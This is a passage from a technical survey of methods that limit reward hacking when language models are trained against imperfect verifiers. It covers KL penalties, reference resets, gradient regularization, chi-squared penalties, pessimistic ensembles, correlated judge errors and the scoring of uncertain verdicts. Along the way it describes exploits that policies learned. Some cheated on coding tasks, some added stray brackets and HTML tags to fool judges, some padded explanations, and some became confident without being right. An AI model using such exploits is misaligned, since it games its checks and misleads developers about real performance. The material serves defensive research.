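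In a real model, neither the probabilities nor the carry-over are equal. Li and colleagues therefore replace the plain fraction of accepting prompts with a weighted one. For a wrong answer $h$ that the prompts in the set $U$ accept, it is

$$u_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_{x' \in U} K_{x'}\,\pi(h \mid x')}{\sum_{x'} K_{x'}\,\pi(h \mid x')}$$

where $K_{x'}$ measures how strongly an update to $h$ on prompt $x'$ carries over to the prompt of interest. When these weights are positive, the push is upward if $u_{\text{eff}}$ is greater than $V$ and downward if it is smaller. This describes only one of the ways in which prompts influence each other. It predicted the direction of their combined influence correctly in 93% of averages over prompts, but for only 70% of individual prompts.

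A control experiment confirmed that sharing the transformer across prompts was responsible. When each prompt had its own copy, the number of prompts on which the error was accepted made almost no difference. With the error accepted on every prompt, accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 84.0% for the shared model.

The result also matters for repairing verifiers. Starting from a verifier with both kinds of error, the researchers removed either the one wrong answer accepted on every prompt or the 64 wrong answers accepted on one prompt each. Each repair removed 64 accepted prompt-answer pairs, but accuracy was 98.7% after the first and 90.9% after the second. The gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate.

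Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the version in which each planted answer passed on only one prompt. At $\beta = 0.3$, the hacked share returned to the reference model's level and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Applying the formula for the optimum to the distribution on which they trained the base model gives almost the same accuracy, about 0.82, with planted answers at about 11% of responses and other wrong answers at 7%. The penalty lowered accuracy by restoring errors that training had suppressed and by keeping some probability on rejected answers where the base model was weak. It should help when training would otherwise amplify an error, as with the answer accepted on all 64 prompts.

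### Weak penalties in language models

Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why exploits didn't spread in leaky coding tests, where each leak helps on only one task. They haven't tested this explanation on language models. If they are right, a pull towards the reference model should be useful in environments like Countdown-Code, where the exploit works on every task.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating, and then trained it with RLVR at KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hacking rate exceeded 96% at every setting.

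These coefficients were probably too small to matter. If the reference model cheats 10% of the time, a policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from it. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.023 points of reward, far less than the gain from passing every time.

Another explanation, from Damani and colleagues, is that the penalty compares tokens while cheating is a property of the whole response. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the expected token penalties add up to the divergence of the whole response. But that total can be small if an exploit changes only a few tokens.

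*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about training that rewards agreement with the majority answer. The policy can make its samples agree by changing only the final answer, whereas changing the reasoning is penalized at many tokens. For example, raising one token's probability from 2% to near certainty adds about 3.9 nats of KL divergence, while a change of 0.05 nats at each of 300 reasoning tokens adds 15.

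In a story-writing task, Damani and colleagues rewarded stories that a judge model preferred to human ones, and compared 15 features, such as genre and pacing, with those of human stories. Raising the KL coefficient kept the stories closer to human writing but limited the gain in win rate, while removing the penalty raised the win rate and moved the stories further from human writing. In their main RLVR run, more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

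One method keeps a weak KL penalty and also rewards responses that resemble demonstrations. A discriminator network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses. A passing response earns the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration, and a failing response earns zero. If cheating becomes common in the policy's responses, the discriminator can learn to give cheating responses a low probability, which lowers their reward. On Countdown-Code, this method reduced the hacking rate to 1%. It assumes that the demonstrations mostly show honest work, and it requires suitable features for the comparison.

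A penalty can also delay a decline without preventing it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for its own confidence, with no verifier. The model learned to be confident without being right, and in many runs its answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000. The table gives its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with each of four confidence measures used as the reward.

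| Reward | No penalty, peak | No penalty, end | $\beta = 0.005$, peak | $\beta = 0.005$, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |

The large difference in the first row is misleading, because the penalized run ended at step 80 and the other at step 200. With token entropy, the penalty made the model collapse to very short answers instead of maximum-length ones, and final accuracy was lower. On a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty again slowed the loss of variety without substantially improving final accuracy.

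### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. The penalty then keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself. If that version has already learned an exploit, the penalty discourages the policy from unlearning it.

Resetting the reference weakens the KL penalty's protection, and the formula for the optimum shows by how much. Each completed round multiplies a response's weight by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ rounds multiply it by $e^{ir/\beta}$. This is the same as training once against the original reference with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. On the example prompt with $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit makes up 8.4% of responses after one round and 16.7% after five. If an exploit scores higher than honest work, its odds relative to honest work grow with every round.

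Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found resets useful with learned reward models. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a separate gold reward model. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen model. The resets made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. No fixed coefficient the researchers tried on the smaller Pythia model matched the resets, so a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation.

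They attribute the benefit to training for a long time within each round. After the reward stopped rising, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. The next round started from a region where the reward was more trustworthy.

### Penalizing steep gradients

Gradient regularization pursues this effect directly. If $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, the method maximizes

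$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

The second term penalizes a policy whose reward would change sharply if its parameters changed slightly, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate this term's effect, the training code computes the gradient, shifts the parameters a little along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two gradients. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

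The penalty steers the policy towards flat optima, where small changes in parameters barely affect the reward, rather than tying it to a particular model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a flat optimum in parameters also implies that similar responses get similar scores. They assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, so a large difference in score between two nearly identical responses must be an error, such as when stray brackets turn a rejected answer into an accepted one.

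They state this as a lower bound on the reward's excess error in predicting preferences:

$$\text{excess error} \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

Here $P$ is the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in score by more than $K$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The true rewards of such a pair differ by at most $L\delta$, which must be less than $K$. Reducing the number of such pairs lowers this minimum error.

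The inference from flat parameters to similar scores assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, an assumption that doesn't hold for text. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Verifier and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
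|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The rule-based reward scored correctness and added a bonus for correct formatting, and the unregularized policy focused too much on the bonus. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the unregularized policy's accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, while the gradient-regularized policy's accuracy rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call this focus on easy questions a form of reward hacking, but it involves no false positives.

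The judge experiments are the more relevant test. The judge had access to the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but the unregularized policy still exploited it by adding excess brackets and new HTML tags. The gradient grew as this began, so its size might serve as a warning sign.

The researchers acknowledge that the method may favour flat but incorrect regions and could cause reward hacking in them. They didn't see this in their experiments, but pass/fail verifiers can produce such regions. If an exploit works on every prompt and the policy always uses it, the reward saturates, so the gradient and the penalty are zero. The near-miss errors that Egashira and colleagues planted came close to this state.

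### Penalizing unfamiliar states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the policy close to a base policy, as KL does, but change both the measure of distance and what it compares. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the factor by which each response has become more common, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor. If a policy always uses an exploit that initially had a one-in-a-million probability, its KL divergence is 13.8 nats and its chi-squared divergence is almost a million.

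Their theory assumes that the measured reward has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under the base policy. They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, and raising that bound amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = s\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured reward under the base policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, points out, a weaker correlation ties the policy more closely to the reference.

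On the example prompt, $r$ is about 0.90 and $\lambda$ about 0.14. The reference model scores 0.12 on this objective and a policy that always exploits scores only 0.02, so always exploiting is no longer an improvement. But a policy that always passes and keeps the original 5-to-1 odds of honest solutions to exploits scores 0.62, while a purely honest one scores 0.58. The best policy therefore still exploits the task 16.7% of the time, the same rate that the KL-penalized policy approaches as $\beta$ goes to zero. This isn't reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because they use the term only when the true reward falls below the base policy's.

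The penalty compares how often the trained policy and the base policy reach each state and take each action there. This matters for agents that act over many steps, because small changes in individual actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a controller that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step kept its actions close to that policy's but drove glucose far outside the healthy range.

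The base policy's true reward in that simulation was −72.6 (in thousands). Training without a penalty lowered it to −599.0, and a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no improvement on the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. For a language model that writes a single response, comparing states and actions is the same as comparing responses, so the two penalties differ only in the divergence they use. In that setting, chi-squared did slightly better than KL, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81, compared with 9.16 without a penalty.

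Setting $\lambda$ by the formula requires knowing the correlation, which a developer would have to estimate by checking a sample of the base policy's responses more carefully. This estimate is unreliable when exploits are rare. If the base policy solves a task honestly 10% of the time and exploits it once in a million responses, the correct $\lambda$ is about 0.001, which makes the penalty just large enough to cancel the reward of a policy that always exploits. But a sample with no exploits gives an estimated correlation of 1 and a $\lambda$ of zero, which removes the penalty.

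## Pessimistic ensembles of verifiers and reward models

A pessimistic ensemble sets the reward at or near the lowest score from several verifiers or reward models, so an exploit has to score well with all or nearly all of them to get as much reward as a genuine solution. This targets errors in the score, whereas a KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, whether helpful or harmful.

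### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For $K$ members with scores $r_1, \ldots, r_K$, these are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. The mean isn't pessimistic, because one member that badly overscores a response can raise it. The minimum stays honest as long as at least one member doesn't overscore the response.

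Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The formula gives the lowest value an adversary can reach by reweighting the members, where the value is their weighted average score plus a penalty of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal and the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$.

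Suppose three members score a response 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0. At $\beta = 1$, the adversary gives 58% of the weight to the member that scored 0, which lowers the average score to 0.42. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.12 gives a unified score of about 0.55.

| $\beta$ | Unified score | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
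| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.44 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a value below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate more of the distribution's shape than its variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

If all three members score an exploit at 1, every rule returns 1 at every $\beta$, so the exploit receives the full reward.

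The mean and the unified score differ greatly at the KL optimum. Suppose all three members accept honest solutions and reject failures on the example prompt, and $\beta$ is 0.1 for both the adversary and the KL penalty. An exploit that all three accept makes up 16.7% of the optimal policy's responses, as it did with a single verifier. If only two accept it, its share is 0.7% under the mean and about 0.003% under the unified score.

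Under GRPO without a KL penalty, a small reward for the exploit can be as harmful as a large one. If the exploit is the only response in a group of 16 with a reward above zero, it gets the same advantage whether its reward is 1, 0.67 or 0.55. Taking the minimum gives it 0, so all 16 rewards are equal and the group produces no update. The variance rule also gives it 0 if $\lambda = 3$, and a lower reward than a failed response if $\lambda$ is higher. Softer pessimism reduces the exploit's reward relative to honest work but doesn't stop GRPO from reinforcing it on prompts where nothing else passes.

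### Requiring every verifier to accept

With pass/fail verifiers, taking the minimum means accepting a response only if every verifier accepts it. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong answer with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. They all accept a right answer with probability $0.9^3$, or 72.9%, so the ensemble rejects 27.1% of right answers. If they always make the same errors, the ensemble behaves like one verifier.

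In the half-shared case below, all three verifiers err together 5% of the time, and each also makes enough independent errors to bring its total error rate to 10%.

| Errors | Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | One verifier | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Independent | All three accept | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.73 |
| Independent | Majority accepts | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
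| Half shared | All three accept | 5.0% | 19.2% | 0.76 |
| Half shared | Majority accepts | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.88 |
| Fully shared | Either rule | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |

Measured by J, requiring unanimity is worse than using one verifier unless the verifiers share all their errors, while a majority vote is better than one verifier. Unanimity is therefore a poor defence against random errors. The reason to require it is to block exploits, since a policy that learns to fool two of the three verifiers every time will pass a majority vote but not a unanimous one.

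These percentages are averages over all wrong answers, but training reinforces the wrong answers that pass most often. If an exploit passes each verifier 90% of the time, it passes all three 73% of the time even when the verifiers' errors are independent.

Adding a weak verifier can also do harm without helping. Of the two MATH-500 verifiers described earlier, the rule-based checker already rejects wrong answers, but also rejects 10.4% of right ones. Requiring both verifiers to accept would raise that to 24.9% if their errors on right answers were independent.

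### Two experiments with different conclusions

The main evidence for pessimistic ensembles comes from reward models trained on preferences. Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five members with the same pretrained model and training data but different random seeds.

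They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model.

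In PPO training without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline in gold score but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the decline without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement between the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean but only by about 20% under the variance rule, so the variance penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

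Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to put the reward models' scores on a common scale. Preference data determine only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so each model's scores can include a different constant offset. Taking the minimum would then tend to select the model with the lowest offset. To prevent this, they added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

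On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the largest single reward models beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts, as scored by a still larger reward model. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the score from the still larger model sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened often with single reward models, in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles, and only at the smallest size with pretraining ensembles. Scores from a separate judge that wasn't trained on the preference data showed more such declines.

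Several exploits survived even the pretraining ensembles:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Policies trained on summary quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

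Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated these exploits using the mean of the ensemble's rewards. When each of the five members supplied the reward alone, the list format reached half of all answers for only three of them, so the minimum might have limited the lists somewhat better. It is unlikely to have stopped the omission of numbers, which appeared with every member. In their wider comparison, the minimum generally did worse than the other rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

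The two experiments have different sources of error. Random label noise causes different mistakes in each member, and a pessimistic rule handles those well. Human preferences contain regularities that every member learns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Training then produces summaries far longer than any in the data, and all the members extend the same preference to them. Ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but may wrongly agree about responses far from both.

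### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Suppose each member's score is the response's true quality plus a shared error $c$ and an individual error $u_i$, all independent of one another. Then

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

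where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores on one response. Subtracting the average score from each member's score removes the true quality and the shared error together, which is why $\text{Var}(c)$ doesn't appear in the second expression.

With five members, a shared variance of 0.2 and an individual variance of 0.8, the expected disagreement is 0.64 and the mean's error variance is 0.36. Swapping the two variances lowers the disagreement to 0.16 but raises the error variance to 0.84. A developer who watched only the disagreement would trust the second ensemble more. Adding members doesn't help much, because the error variance cannot fall below the shared variance.

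No way of combining the scores can detect an error that every member shares. If a response's true quality is lower by some amount and every member's error is higher by the same amount, the scores don't change. Three scores of 1 are therefore the same evidence whether the response is right or an exploit that all three members accept. Moya and colleagues' proof about swapping exploits and honest solutions uses the same logic, and it applies to any ensemble whose only information is its own verdicts.

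Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors behave. A single outside judge gives a distorted estimate, because its noise can't be distinguished from an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They consider this independence most credible when the measures work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge model that isn't in the ensemble.

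### How much judges share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in nine language models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as right. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\rho = 0.391$. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

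$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges the result is 2.18, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Better ways of weighting the votes, even with access to the right answers, closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

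People often disagree about such items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli found the same pattern when judges chose the better of two responses, where nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each judge chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth 1.41 independent votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each err 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that both are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent, so the second judge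 is right on less than half of the pairs that the first gets wrong.

Both measurements used fixed sets of responses. During training, a policy can shift its responses towards the shared errors, so agreement may become less reliable.

### Choosing members with different errors

Changing the seed, prompt or provider often does little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their seed, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the prompt style had no measurable effect on RewardBench. The errors of frontier judges from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 for three Gemini models.

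Different pretraining helps more than different fine-tuning, as the T5 experiments showed, but it is much more expensive. Combining judges of different capability also reduces the correlation between their errors, to only 0.07 for a frontier judge and a smaller open model. But the open models were right only about 66% of the time. By the same calculation as before, a frontier judge and an open model would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs and both right on only 62%, compared with 4.8% and 89% for two frontier judges. Requiring agreement with an open model instead of a second frontier judge would therefore discard many more correct verdicts for a small reduction in shared errors.

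Combining different kinds of check is more promising for verifiable tasks. A stock phrase that raises a judge's score doesn't make a broken program pass its tests, and a program that overwrites its tests may still get a low score from a judge that reads the code. An exploit therefore has to pass two unrelated checks at once. This argument rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

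Another form of pessimism doesn't depend on disagreement at all. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of responses that look unlike those a model normally writes. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well on familiar responses and poorly on unusual ones, so they use its squared prediction error as a penalty:

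$$r_{\text{caution}} = r - \lambda \,\|\text{predicted features} - \text{actual features}\|^2$$

This can lower the score of an unusual-looking exploit even if every member of an ensemble would accept it. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K and tested the method on best-of-n selection with responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy when selecting from 512 responses.

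| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer samples before its accuracy declined, and the penalty prevented most of that decline. On the other two benchmarks, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response. The reward model evidently ranked responses poorly there, so those gains are stronger evidence that avoiding a bad score helps than that correcting one does.

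The choice of features to predict affects the result. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, predicting the reward model's features gave 81.0% at the best setting, while predicting a random network's features gave 74.9%.

Like a KL penalty, this penalty doesn't distinguish a novel solution from a novel exploit. It also often misses exploits that the model already produces, because they look familiar to the predictor. The experiments used the penalized score only for selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. A policy trained with that score as its reward could learn exploits that look familiar to the predictor, and the experiments didn't test this.

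### A conservative start can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested whether conservative training protects a policy during later training. They first trained Qwen3-14B on fixed preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO), setting DPO's KL coefficient to 0.31, 1.0 or 2.38. They then trained each resulting policy on the mean score of three reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K.

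They measure damage by dividing the reward and the accuracy each by its starting value, then adding up the gap whenever the reward is higher. The most conservative starting policy had the most damage, with a total of 145.8, compared with 31.1 and 43.0 for the other two.

The result is a useful warning, but the evidence for it is weak. It covers three settings in one model family, and the gap was negative for most of the training. In the least conservative run the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement was zero and the calculation divides by that measurement plus a tiny constant. The later training also used a penalty that grew with the original coefficient, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

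Two findings don't fit the proposed explanation that conservative training narrows the policy's responses and pushes them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. The policies' outputs were almost equally varied in all three cases, and the more conservative policies' responses were closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with the coefficient, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the reward was the mean of the models' scores, which didn't penalize the policy for exploiting that disagreement, so the experiment doesn't count against pessimistic scoring.

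### Little evidence from RLVR itself

Almost no studies have tested pessimistic ensembles in RLVR. Gupta and Joshi list methods for combining judges as untested in reinforcement learning. Only seven of the studies they survey tested any defence against exploitable false positives during training. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues did train policies, but on learned preferences, so their numbers may not carry over to test suites and answer checkers.

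Some RLVR systems combine verifiers in the opposite way. When a rule-based checker rejects a response, these systems consult a model and accept the response if the model does, in order to recover correct answers that the checker missed. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.3 to 2.8 points from such combinations. But this is equivalent to taking the maximum of the two scores, so an exploit succeeds if it works on either verifier.

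*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports scoring low when in doubt. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The model had to cite the features of the request that determined the decision, and the researchers could compute the true score of every explanation. They trained the model with deliberately flawed verifiers, one at a time.

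One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. The policy learned to cite features that didn't matter, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier scored it at 0.940. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871. At the same rate of wrongly ranked pairs of explanations, verifiers that overscored did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underscored, although this ratio comes from only four verifiers and the damage varied across repeated runs. Underscoring isn't always safer. In a GSM8K experiment the researchers cite, random false negatives did more harm than random false positives.

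Another of their flawed verifiers measured how many of the relevant features the explanation cited. The policy padded its explanations again, ending with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. An explanation that cites every feature satisfies both verifiers, so an ensemble that took their minimum would still give it full marks. Adding a verifier that measures what fraction of the cited features are relevant would lower the explanation's score.

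## Scoring verdicts the verifier is unsure of

Pessimistic ensembles lower the reward when their verifiers disagree. Most training runs have only one verifier, and sometimes it returns no verdict, or one the developer has little reason to trust. The training code still has to assign the response a reward.

With code, a common cause of uncertain verdicts is a timeout. A program that runs past the time limit may contain an endless loop, or it may be correct but slow. Some tests are flaky, passing a program on one run and failing it on the next, for instance because they depend on timing or random numbers. A response may also be truncated at the length limit before it states a final answer. A judge model may put the probability that a response is right near 50%, or change its verdict on a second reading. Ambiguous answer formats raise the separate question of how strictly to read them.

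When a verifier is unsure about a response, a developer can count it as a failure or a pass, give it partial credit, drop it from the batch, subtract a penalty or refer it to a second verifier.

### One uncertain verdict in a group of eight

Suppose three responses in a group of eight pass, four fail and one gets an uncertain verdict. The table gives the advantages before any division by the standard deviation.

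| Treatment of the uncertain response | Its reward | Its advantage | Each pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Pass | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half credit | 0.5 | +0.06 | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Dropped | – | None | +0.57 | −0.43 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.81 | +0.69 | −0.31 |

Referring the response to a second verifier leads to the first or second row, depending on the new verdict.

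If an uncertain response gets partial credit $c$ and the other seven responses have an average reward of 3/7, its advantage is $(7c-3)/8$ before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is positive when $c$ is above 3/7. The other responses' average varies by prompt, so the same credit can encourage uncertain responses on one prompt and discourage them on another. When the other seven all fail, the division gives a response with half credit the same advantage as one with full credit, +2.65, so on the hardest prompts half credit encourages an uncertain response as strongly as a pass would.

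### What each choice teaches

Suppose the policy can approach a programming problem in three ways. A thorough solution is always right but times out 40% of the time. A simple solution always finishes and is right 65% of the time. A junk response is always wrong and always gets an uncertain verdict.

| Treatment of uncertain verdicts | Thorough | Simple | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True reward) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 |
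| Failure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Pass | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Half credit | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | −0.50 |

Counting timeouts as failures trains the policy to prefer the simple solution, although the thorough one is better. The penalty strengthens this preference by widening the gap from 0.05 to 0.25. But both choices remove the incentive to write junk. Counting timeouts as passes creates a new exploit, because an endless loop earns full reward.

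Half credit ranks all three correctly here, but only because the simple solution succeeds more than half the time. On a problem where honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, junk would get five times as much reward per attempt. A drift towards responses that nobody can judge should therefore begin on hard prompts.

A developer could instead audit a sample of the responses the verifier is unsure of and set the credit to the fraction that are right. If 30% are right, a credit of 0.3 is correct on average, but only for the current mix of responses. On tasks where the policy succeeds less than 30% of the time, it earns more reward by producing responses that leave the verifier unsure, whether or not they are right. The fraction that are right may then fall.

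Dropping a response the verifier is unsure of has the same effect as giving it the average reward of the other responses. A junk response then gains nothing over an average one, but training never discourages it, and it does better than a genuine attempt that fails.

When a model gives a numerical score, the developer makes the same choice by setting a threshold for acceptance. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check.

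| Threshold | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

J is almost the same at the lowest and highest thresholds, so it gives little reason to prefer either. But the lowest threshold accepts more than twice as many wrong responses, which gives the policy many more potential exploits.

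### Truncated responses

A truncated response has failed the task if the task includes finishing within the limit. But scoring it zero lowers the probability of every token in it, including sound reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. Gupta and Joshi cite one finding that penalties for truncation add noise to the reward, and another that leaving truncated responses out of the update helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. Presumably a short limit cuts off many good attempts, while a response that is still unfinished at a long limit is more often repeating itself.

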